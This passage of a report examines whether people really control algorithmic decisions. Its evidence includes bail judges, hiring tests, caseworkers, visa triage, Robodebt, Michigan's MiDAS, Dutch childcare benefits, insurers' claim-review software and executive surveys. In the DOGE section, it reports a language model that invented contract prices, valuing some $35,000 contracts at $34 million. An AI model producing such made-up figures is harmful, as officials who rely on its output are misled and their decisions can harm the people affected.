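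They couldn't simply compare judges' misconduct rates. A lenient judge releases riskier people, so more of them will get into trouble even if she predicts risk very well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores:

effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

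A positive number means that her overrides made things worse.

The selective-labels problem arises here too, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge kept in jail. To address this, the researchers relied on the rota, which assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their records show approximately how all low-scoring defendants would behave if released. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

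On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% overrode it no better than chance. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

An override log would not have shown who these better judges were. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They also had similar politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

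The researchers found that the weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. These judges also became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race.

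These results seriously undermine the idea that the power to override is enough for control. Most of these judges had that power and used it regularly, but their departures did not track the one thing the law told them to consider. Overriding software at random does not give a person control over the decision, because it leaves the decision to chance.

However, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the better 10%, so a court could not use them to give discretion only to those judges. The method depends heavily on the near-random rota. Without it, the same data are compatible with anything from none to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

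The setting also put the judges at a disadvantage, because they usually decided before speaking to the defendant or a lawyer and so had little chance to learn anything that was not in the report. The single judge in the Wisconsin trial made fewer mistakes than the tool would have made alone. But that trial counted unnecessary bail as a mistake, whereas Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed, so a judge could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

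### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman and colleagues asked a similar question about hiring. Fifteen firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, such as data entry or call-centre work, introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. The firms encouraged hiring managers to use the rating, but managers could still hire whomever they liked.

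Hiring one applicant over another with a better colour rating counts as an exception. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. She has made four exceptions, because she hired the yellow applicant over the four remaining greens. The most she could have made is 16, by hiring both reds over the other eight applicants, so her exception rate is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. The average rate in the study was 22%, which is a share of possible exceptions, not of people hired.

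The firms worried most about turnover. Of the employees who had left, half did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Hoffman and colleagues therefore judged managers by how long their recruits stayed. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% to 7% shorter tenure. Firms also gained less from the test where managers made more exceptions. Introducing it was associated with about 26% longer tenure at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 9% longer at a location one standard deviation above the average.

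Hoffman and colleagues did not see job offers, so a manager in their data might have hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had turned her down. A workplace that good applicants avoid may also be one that people soon leave, which could explain the result. But the result held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green applicant declined. The researchers also compared exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the manager passed over and hired in a later month. Greens and yellows passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red one, respectively. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much.

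The researchers had figures on hourly output for about a quarter of the employees and found no evidence that exceptions raised it. This weakens the explanation that managers were choosing productive workers over loyal ones, and makes bias or mistaken judgement a more likely reason for many of the exceptions, though it can't show which managers were biased.

For a firm, this is a reason to limit exceptions, at least for managers who make a lot of them. It is a weaker reason from an applicant's point of view, because the test predicts who will be useful to the employer, and someone whose answers to a personality questionnaire give her a red score may still deserve consideration. The jobs were also simple, with output that was easy to measure. A manager choosing a head of research has more to learn in an interview and can't measure performance by output per hour.

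### What caseworkers said to each other

Logs contain decisions but not the conversations that led to them. Wildeman and three co-authors studied those conversations in child-protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado. The county videotaped 52 meetings soon after introducing a risk-scoring tool, and the researchers analysed transcripts of the 41 usable recordings.

Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report on average, including three on the family's history, four and a half on the new allegation and almost three on discussion. The county told teams with access to the tool to open the score only after this discussion, and then to take it into account in the final decision. These teams therefore made their own judgement before seeing the score, as some researchers recommend.

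When the score matched a team's own view, the team noted it and moved on. One caseworker said a low score "sounds about right". The researchers never saw a team question such a score.

Middling scores frustrated people. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another thought such scores were useless because the team had to either investigate or close the report. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later left home, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Teams could have used these percentages to set a risk threshold for visits, but they discussed only the score itself.

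Teams discussed the tool longest when its score conflicted with their own judgment. Caseworkers then tended to explain why the score was wrong rather than reconsider their decision. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to old records or to alcohol, or that it did not account for the family's circumstances. Some of these arguments were sound, because the tool did not use the new allegation and could give a very low score to a child with a fresh injury and no history. Others were mistaken. Staff often assumed that parents' criminal records had raised a score, but the model did not use them.

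Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had closed a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing its score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse led the team to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Across the reports, the scores had no detectable relationship with the decisions.

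These teams used the file, several minutes and their authority to disagree, so they were clearly not rubber-stamping. But they gave the software little chance to correct them. If a wrong score had confirmed a wrong decision, the team would not have challenged it, and the case would have counted as a success for both the team and the tool in an agreement rate.

The tool might have had more influence if it had been newer and staff had been better trained. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. They also knew researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful to give reasons.

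Workers can override a score and still accept scoring in general. In a 2022 study, Cheng and colleagues interviewed child-protection workers about how they had used scores while trying to address racial disparities. Wildeman and his co-authors cite that study as evidence that officials may accept scoring but regard a particular tool as flawed or experimental, and use local knowledge to compensate. In a log, these corrections look the same as the poor overrides made by most bail judges. Interviews can reveal what workers intended by a correction, but they are weak evidence that it worked, because people describe their past reasoning from memory.

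### Visa officers who do not see the software's view

Canada has tried to protect officials' independence in a different way, by keeping the software's analysis from them. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the immigration department's published assessment of its software for visitor-visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The software sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer still checks whether each of those applicants is admissible, and may reassess eligibility if something looks wrong. Only officers can refuse applicants. The department does not tell officers the sorting rules or show them the software's analysis.

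Officers can't defer to a recommendation they never receive, so this design should reduce automation bias. It also means no agreement rate exists for refusals. But an officer who has to check an applicant's eligibility from the beginning might guess that the software did not approve that person, and read the file with more suspicion. And if the software sorts a simple application into the wrong group, an officer who doesn't know its rules will find it hard to notice.

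An outsider can't judge from the published assessment whether that exchange is worthwhile. It has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which ask for a long answer, and gives little detail about which facts the software uses or how sorting affects what happens next. It describes a log of overrides, but repeatedly states that many of the supporting records are not public. Canada's National Research Council also reviewed the system. It praised the statistical model, a decision tree, for its transparency, but mainly examined that model and not how officers make decisions.

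Applicants did not get this transparency. One person said a friend had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. The refusal letter said his assets were insufficient for the purpose of his trip. Others compared bank balances and waiting times to work out what officers wanted.

These posts can't show that the software caused a refusal or a delay. Only about 5% of the Reddit material concerned visitor visas, and people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post. The letters may also reflect the use of Chinook more than the triage software. Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel that the department has used since 2018 to condense files into simplified views. Immigration lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on these views and on standard refusal wording. The department replies that Chinook is not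 AI and makes no decisions. Even if that is true, an officer who never sees the triage software's analysis could still depend on Chinook's summary, which determines the facts she sees first.

### What algorithm registers reveal

Dutch authorities publish registers of the algorithms they use. According to the national register's website, citizens and organisations can better control the government if it shows what it does. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on the register of one Dutch city, which they gave a fictitious name. The register listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones, each labelled high or low risk.

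They concentrated on Avola, which caseworkers use to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written rules that the city has translated into software, and legal experts check the translation. It does not make predictions. Its entry lists the data and laws behind it, reports that the city has assessed its effects on privacy and fundamental rights, and explains how to complain. The entry also describes the caseworker's discretion over the final decision.

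That last item describes formal authority. Poland's job centres could have published a similar sentence, since their clerks could also change a result. A reader would need to know more to judge whether caseworkers have real control, including how often they depart from Avola in each direction, how many minutes they spend on a case, what happens to those who disagree, and how many decisions the city later reverses. A register could include most of these figures without revealing anyone's personal data.

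De Troya and colleagues asked eight people from the city administration, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations to map the system around Avola. The participants identified possible hazards that they could not have seen from the register alone, including wrongful refusals of benefits, a decline in the system's performance and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. The researchers had not observed these failures, and eight people can't represent everyone the system affects. Still, the exercise shows how much a reader must already know to ask the right questions about a register entry.

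Rotterdam's Court of Auditors was harsher about that city's register, finding it unclear whom it was meant to inform. Registers may be more useful inside government. Research that de Troya and colleagues cite found that filling one in can make an organisation take stock of its algorithms and check that it has dealt with the risks.

In Poland, the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the labour ministry for details of the profiling tool and had to go to court over part of its request. The foundation eventually published the interview questions and scoring rules, which helped unemployed people understand their profiles and, in some cases, manipulate them.

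## What inquiries and lawsuits found when systems failed

A public inquiry can find out why leaders adopted a system and which warnings they ignored, because it can demand internal documents and question the people who wrote them. An override log only records what officials did with each recommendation. Australia's royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients of owing money, obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the preface to the commission's findings, which describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

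Five questions make it easier to compare failures: what the system showed the official, what else the official could see, how long they had, whether they could change the result, and who was held responsible for it afterwards. Lawsuits can also help answer these questions, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and many cases settle before a judge decides whether they are true.

### A year's pay divided by 26

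Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, aimed to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Australian law sets these benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures could cover a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software divided a year's pay by 26 and assigned the result to every fortnight. If that amount was more than the person had reported while on benefits, the government asked them to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they couldn't.

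Maya is an invented student who claims an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$400 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above that. Maya works full-time from July, when the Australian tax year starts, until December, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight. In January she starts a course and claims the benefit. She correctly reports that she earns nothing, so she owes nothing.

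Her pay for the year is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000. The software divides this by 26 and calculates her benefit as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. At that income her benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$200, so the software calculates that she was overpaid A$300 in each of 13 fortnights. The debt is A$3,900, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to A$4,290.

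The table compares her with Tom, who really did earn A$1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it after claiming the benefit in January.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Pay per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Pay for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Benefit received per fortnight from January | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight from January | A$500 | A$200 |
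| True overpayment | A$0 | A$3,900 |
| Overpayment according to averaging | A$3,900 | A$3,900 |

Averaging gives the right answer for Tom but the wrong one for Maya, and their annual totals don't show which is which. More accurate arithmetic would not have helped, because the software had no record of which months Maya worked. If her employer had reported them, the software could have spread her pay over those months only and found no debt. But employers did not have to tell the tax office which part of the financial year an employee had worked.

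Maya's year resembles Deanna Amato's. Amato worked full-time for six months, then began studying and claiming a student benefit. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) puts her alleged debt at just over A$3,200, while The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019) gives A$2,754. After she sued, the benefits agency, Centrelink, asked her employers for details and reduced the debt to A$1.48.

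People like Tom were rare. Whiteford later analysed government data for the royal commission. He reported in Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% on youth payments and about 5% on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income throughout the year. The government had itself spent decades encouraging recipients to take part-time and casual work, which made their incomes less regular.

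### No official on the case

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the inquiry's overview, explains that a mismatch used to prompt an investigation. Each year, compliance officers examined about 20,000 files with the largest and most suspicious differences. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to say what it had paid and when.

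Robodebt removed most of this work. From September 2016 the government sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the number of people officers had previously investigated in a year. The designers intended most cases to involve no official. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for a job five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months.

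If a person did not reply, the software averaged their pay and raised a debt, so silence was treated as an answer, as it was with Illinois's default health plans. In pilots in 2015 only about 40% of people had made contact, so the government could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts this way against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some had moved house and never received the letter. Others logged in and confirmed that the annual figure was correct, without being warned that the software would then spread it evenly over the year.

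Staff left their division's telephone number out of the letters to force people to respond online. Compliance officers also had instructions to direct people to the website. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the software as "extremely rigid", unable to depart from its fixed rules.

Putting an official back on each case would not have solved the problem. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still used tax data to raise a debt if nobody replied. An official who follows an instruction to divide by 26 gets the same wrong answer as a computer. The older process protected people because officers had to look for evidence before they claimed that a debt existed.

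Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, its automated fraud-detection program. MiDAS could spread a worker's quarterly pay over every week of the quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through seemed to have worked while claiming benefits. The agency also sent some questionnaires to online accounts that people had long since stopped checking, and MiDAS could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the amount in dispute.

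The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. About 85% of the findings made by software alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of those made with some staff involvement. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap does not show how many errors they prevented. But the human check was inadequate if about 44% of the findings involving staff were still wrong.

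Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. In 2022 the state's supreme court held that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state later agreed to the settlement that Dedyaev describes. Before the settlement, Michigan had taken tax refunds and wages from people who owed it nothing.

### Reviewers with too little to go on

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials reviewed files that software had selected. From 2013, the tax authority chose benefit applications for manual checks using a risk model that learned from past cases. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who received high-scoring files got no explanation of the scores. They therefore did not know whether there was a good reason to suspect a family.

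Reviewers also worked under a harsh reading of the law, which let the authority reclaim the whole benefit if parents could not prove they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until 2019, so appealing seldom helped.

In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee called the childcare benefits scandal an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but assessing the claims has taken years.

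The risk model was only part of the cause. Many of the worst-affected families came under suspicion because investigators were pursuing their childcare agency and treated all its customers as possible fraudsters. Switching off the model would not have protected them or changed the rule that left families with ruinous debts over small gaps in their paperwork.

The missing condition at the American health insurer Cigna was time. Its PxDx program checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which the company would pay for a particular test. A company doctor then signed off the refusals. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told them that reviewers could submit 50 refusals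 at a time without opening the files.

Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. If so, the program did not stop patients from getting tests, but it could still leave them with unexpected bills. Cigna's reply also does not explain what a doctor could learn about a patient in 1.2 seconds.

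Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had not given their insurance claims the individual medical review it owed them. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their legal claims and allowed others to continue. The judge decided only that the remaining allegations, if true, could amount to a breach of the law. The doctors' names were on the refusals, which exposed them to blame for the system's failures, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but the policyholders sued Cigna, which had designed the process.

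The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns whether staff were free to disagree with an algorithm. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days of nursing care an older patient would need after leaving hospital. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and that staff risked discipline if they did not. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A case manager under such a target could know that a patient still could not climb stairs, yet have a strong incentive to end the stay on schedule.

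UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to planning care, and that doctors decide what to cover under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that the program had an error rate of 90%, based on patients winning about nine in ten appeals. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. At that rate, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals, which would be very little evidence about the other 998 decisions. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so 90% is not a sound estimate of the program's errors. But with so few appeals, the company can't treat the absence of complaints as proof that its decisions were right.

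In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, since its policy documents said clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The court therefore has to ask what the people in the process actually did, which is close to the question Dutch judges asked about Uber's review team.

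Regulators have responded to these practices. Since January 2024, federal rules have required private Medicare insurers to consider each patient's circumstances when deciding whether care is necessary. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make such decisions, and insurers there cannot refuse care on the basis of an algorithm alone. Both rules address the right problem, but to check whether insurers comply, regulators will need records of how long reviewers spend on each case and which files they open, because a signature does not show whether a review took 1.2 seconds or 20 minutes.

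A language model caused similar difficulties at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. In early 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, looked for contracts that the department could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code that DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia had written for this, and reported that June that the code prompted a model to mark a contract as "munchable" if the department could do without it. The model received only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It sometimes made up the price, and valued some contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable".

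According to ProPublica, staff who wanted to keep a contract sometimes had only a few hours and a single sentence to justify it. Lavingia accepted that the code had made mistakes and said that nobody should act on its output without checking it. The department replied that its employees had reviewed the contracts before cancelling any. ProPublica found that the department had ended about two dozen of the contracts on the list, but this doesn't show that the model caused those cancellations, because staff might have chosen some of them anyway.

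The evidence on this case comes from journalism and leaked documents, not from an inquiry with the power to question the officials who made the cuts. It does show how instructions to a model can contain policy decisions. Lavingia, who had no background in health care or government contracting, wrote the model's definitions of the services the department could provide for itself. A reviewer who saw only the word "munchable" would not have known those definitions.

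### Leaders who had been warned

Robodebt's calculation was a simple division by 26, and the government's own lawyers had pointed out the problem before the scheme began. The name wrongly suggests a computer out of control. The table lists the main warnings that the royal commission described and what the government did after each.

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet |
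| December 2016 | The national council of welfare organisations told a minister that averaging produced wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those people's debts and continued averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
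| March 2019 | Government lawyers said that averaging had no legal basis in a former student's case | The department reduced her debt to nothing, which avoided a court ruling |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged pay could not establish a debt without other evidence | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

One tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, delivered five such rulings between April and September 2017. The government did not renew his membership that September. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients could not learn from them that they had a good case. An appeal can correct one person's debt but leave a faulty policy in place, unless somebody has a duty to act on what the appeals reveal.

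Officials also influenced what ministers knew. In February 2015 two ministers received a document saying that the proposal would need a change in the law. One of them, Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, approved further work on it. By early March the proposal stated that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as one of 51 social services proposals for that year's budget.

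The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official in the department that ran the scheme, had intentionally misled colleagues in the social services department as they prepared the submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in social services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. The Ombudsman's report in April of that year concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and ministers used the report to answer critics for more than two years.

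This is a clear case of real authority moving away from the people with formal authority, as Aghion and Tirole's model describes. The Cabinet committee had the right to reject averaging but could not exercise it, because the proposal omitted the fact that would have given it a reason to. Real authority went to the officials who drafted the proposal, and software had no part in that. Explaining the algorithm better to front-line staff would not have helped the committee.

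Ministers shared responsibility for the failure. They had set the goal of saving money, and the royal commission described public servants who went to great lengths to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Newspapers reported the wrong debts throughout December 2016 and January 2017. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme then, but it continued for nearly three more years.

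When the government decided to stop the scheme, a minister announced the decision on 19 November 2019 and officials carried it out. Nobody first had to regain control of the software, which is strong evidence that the algorithm had not taken the decision away from leaders. They had the authority to end the scheme throughout, and from early 2017 they had ample reason to ask whether they should.

The scheme still depended on automation, because officers who had to read each file could not have pursued the 866,857 possible overpayments in the original proposal. Automation also meant that no officer had to listen to each person before demanding money from them. It therefore let ministers pursue a large number of people, without reducing the ministers' own power.

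The scheme was also hard to give up because the government had announced that the package containing it would save A$1.7 billion over five years, and ending it would have left a gap in the budget. Dedyaev's institutional ratchet describes this pressure well. The pressure came from a published savings target, which a government could just as easily set for a scheme run by clerks.

In the Dutch affair, as in Australia, people inside the organisation understood the problem and said so, but nobody with the power to change the policy acted. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Its leaders did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only years later.

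Inquiries have established that leaders ignored warnings and that some officials hid them, but not that every minister involved knew the scheme broke the law. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) found that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. The judge saw little evidence that they actually knew it was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. Whiteford argued in the same year that policy-makers had known by the first half of 2017. The royal commission later obtained many more documents and found deliberate concealment. The anti-corruption commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not.

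### Who repaid, and who answered

The Federal Court of Australia said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts, and paid a further A$112 million to settle a class action.

Evidence from the royal commission made that settlement look too small, and the claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, requiring the government to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. Claimants who accept a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New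 robodebt class action settlement*. Those who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, up to 13 years after the scheme began.

Taxpayers have paid for all of this, while the individuals responsible have faced few consequences. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial. Inquiries often face this difficulty, since forcing witnesses to answer helps to establish what happened but can make it harder to punish anybody afterwards. This responsibility gap arose from the rules of evidence rather than from the typical cause, software too complicated for anyone to understand.

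The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes to the advice that reaches leaders as well as to software. It said that budget proposals should state whether they need new legislation and attach any legal advice on the question, and that departments should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. If the budget rule had applied in 2015, the Cabinet committee would have seen the lawyers' doubts about averaging.

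The commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Under it, agencies would explain in plain language where they automate decisions, give people a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the rules in the software. The commission separately recommended a body to audit such systems for fairness and technical faults. Services Australia records that the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained in April that nothing had changed on either the framework or the audit body.

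Australia has therefore done more to improve the advice leaders receive than to let outsiders inspect its software. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms better protect individuals' rights but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such harm. A minister who receives honest legal advice can still choose a harsh but lawful policy. An inquiry into the advice would then find nothing wrong, and claimants would need a tribunal or an election to change the policy.

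### Learning only from failures

Inquiries and lawsuits begin after something has gone wrong, so they can show how control breaks down but not how often. Suppose investigators examine 50 failed systems and find that reviewers in 45 of them had too little time. They could not conclude from this that 90% of offices with hurried reviewers will fail. Another 5,000 offices might have equally hurried reviewers but no scandal, either because their software works well or because nobody has noticed the harm.

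The failures that people notice are also unusual. Robodebt sent letters to hundreds of thousands of people, who could compare their experiences and find a lawyer. An applicant whom a hiring program leaves off a shortlist may never suspect an error. Court records and inquiries will therefore contain more cases about wrongful demands for money than about opportunities people never knew they had lost.

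Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. A large department receives many legal opinions, and some of the alarming ones turn out to be mistaken. This is a weak excuse for Robodebt, because several independent sources all warned of the same flaw. Hindsight is a more serious concern when an inquiry treats one worried email among thousands as proof that leaders knew about a problem.

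Michigan's review avoided part of this problem because it re-examined fraud findings from nearly two years, including those that nobody had contested. Its error rates describe one bad system and can't be applied to others. But an agency could re-examine a random sample of its ordinary decisions before anyone sues.

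## Surveys and experiments with executives and political leaders

An investigator can re-examine a caseworker's file years later, but when a chief executive asks a chatbot for advice, often only she knows how it affected her decision. To show that decisions are shifting from leaders to AI, researchers would need a record of what leaders intended before receiving advice, what they decided afterwards, and which options they never saw.

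Suppose a chief executive intends to spend £10 million on a warehouse. An AI system recommends £6 million, and she approves £7 million. She has moved three-quarters of the way from her own figure to the system's, so the advice had a weight of 0.75 on the kind of scale Green and Chen used for risk scores.

If the company recorded only the recommendation and the £7 million, nobody could tell whether the advice changed her mind or she had already meant to spend that amount. Even a record of her first figure would not show earlier influence, such as the software leaving out the option of renting a warehouse. Surveys of leaders show what executives think of AI and how they describe their own use of it, but they usually contain neither of these records.

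### Trust in AI by rank

In August 2026, Charter, an American workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work in companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, reports how many workers at each rank said they trusted AI more than their own judgement.

| Rank | People surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgement |
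|---|---|---|
| Executives, including vice-presidents, owners and founders | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Staff who manage nobody | 2,952 | 16.3% |

About a third of the executives said they trusted AI more than themselves. Managers said so at least as often, although the headline is about executives. The two-point gap between groups of this size could easily be due to chance, so the clear divide is between people who manage others and people who don't.

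Charter surveyed only people who already use AI, so the figures don't describe executives who avoid it. Among all American employees, senior leaders are roughly twice as likely as non-managers to use AI frequently. The gap in trust between leaders and non-managers may therefore be wider across the whole workforce than among AI users.

*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026), published in Fortune, reports further results from the survey. Executives were more than twice as likely as other workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. 81% of executives said they always or usually checked facts in AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers, yet executives were 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted.

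Those last two findings are compatible, because somebody who checks more will probably find more to doubt. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean that 2% of workers and 6.6% of executives use output they doubt, or 20% and 66%. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks executives take the risk because they are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake, but the reported figures don't test this explanation.

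Elliott also told Fortune that AI is good at summaries and high-level answers, which leaders often need, while other staff work on specifics, where its gaps are easier to see. If so, some of the difference in trust may be reasonable. An executive with no legal training may be right to trust a chatbot more than her own guess about employment law in Portugal, but she would have less reason to trust its prediction of whether her head of sales will resign after a reorganisation. A respondent asked about trust in general has to average over both kinds of question.

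Peck cautions that Charter measured self-reported trust, not whether executives follow AI's advice when they make consequential decisions. An executive could trust AI more than herself but seldom consult it, or say she trusts her own judgement but still choose from a list that a chatbot wrote.

### Who asked, and in what words

Other surveys give much higher figures, but most of them asked about something else.

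| Survey | Who answered | Main result | Business of the organisation behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 503 US executives who use AI, among 5,002 workers | 32.8% trust AI more than their own judgement | Workplace research and media |
| Confluent | 200 UK chief executives and other top leaders | 62% use AI to make the majority of their decisions | Data streaming software |
| SAP | Executives | 74% trust AI more than colleagues or friends for business advice | Business software |
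| IBM | Chief executives | Two-thirds are comfortable using AI to "help inform" major strategic decisions | AI software and consulting |
| SAS | 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries | Nearly 90% say AI agents play some decision-making role in their organisation | Analytics software |
| The Conference Board | 775 leaders from several countries | 37% say ownership of AI-related leadership decisions is inconsistent or unclear | Research for member companies |

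Accounts of the Confluent survey differ on what the leaders said. Confluent's own page, *Quick Thinking 2.0*, says that 62% use AI "to make their decisions". The press release reproduced in Finance Derivative's *UK bosses can’t make decisions without AI* makes the much stronger claim that these leaders use it for the majority of their decisions. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* reports that 46% said they now rely more on AI than on colleagues' advice. DIGIT reports that the same 46% "would" rely on AI over colleagues, which describes what they might do rather than what they already do.

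The leaders' answers also don't suggest that AI has replaced their judgement. Although 62% said they used AI to make decisions, 59% said they still frequently relied on gut instinct, so at least 21% said both. According to the press release, 70% second-guess themselves when AI advice conflicts with their own view. That could mean they defer to the AI, or that they recheck their reasoning, as good advice should prompt them to do.

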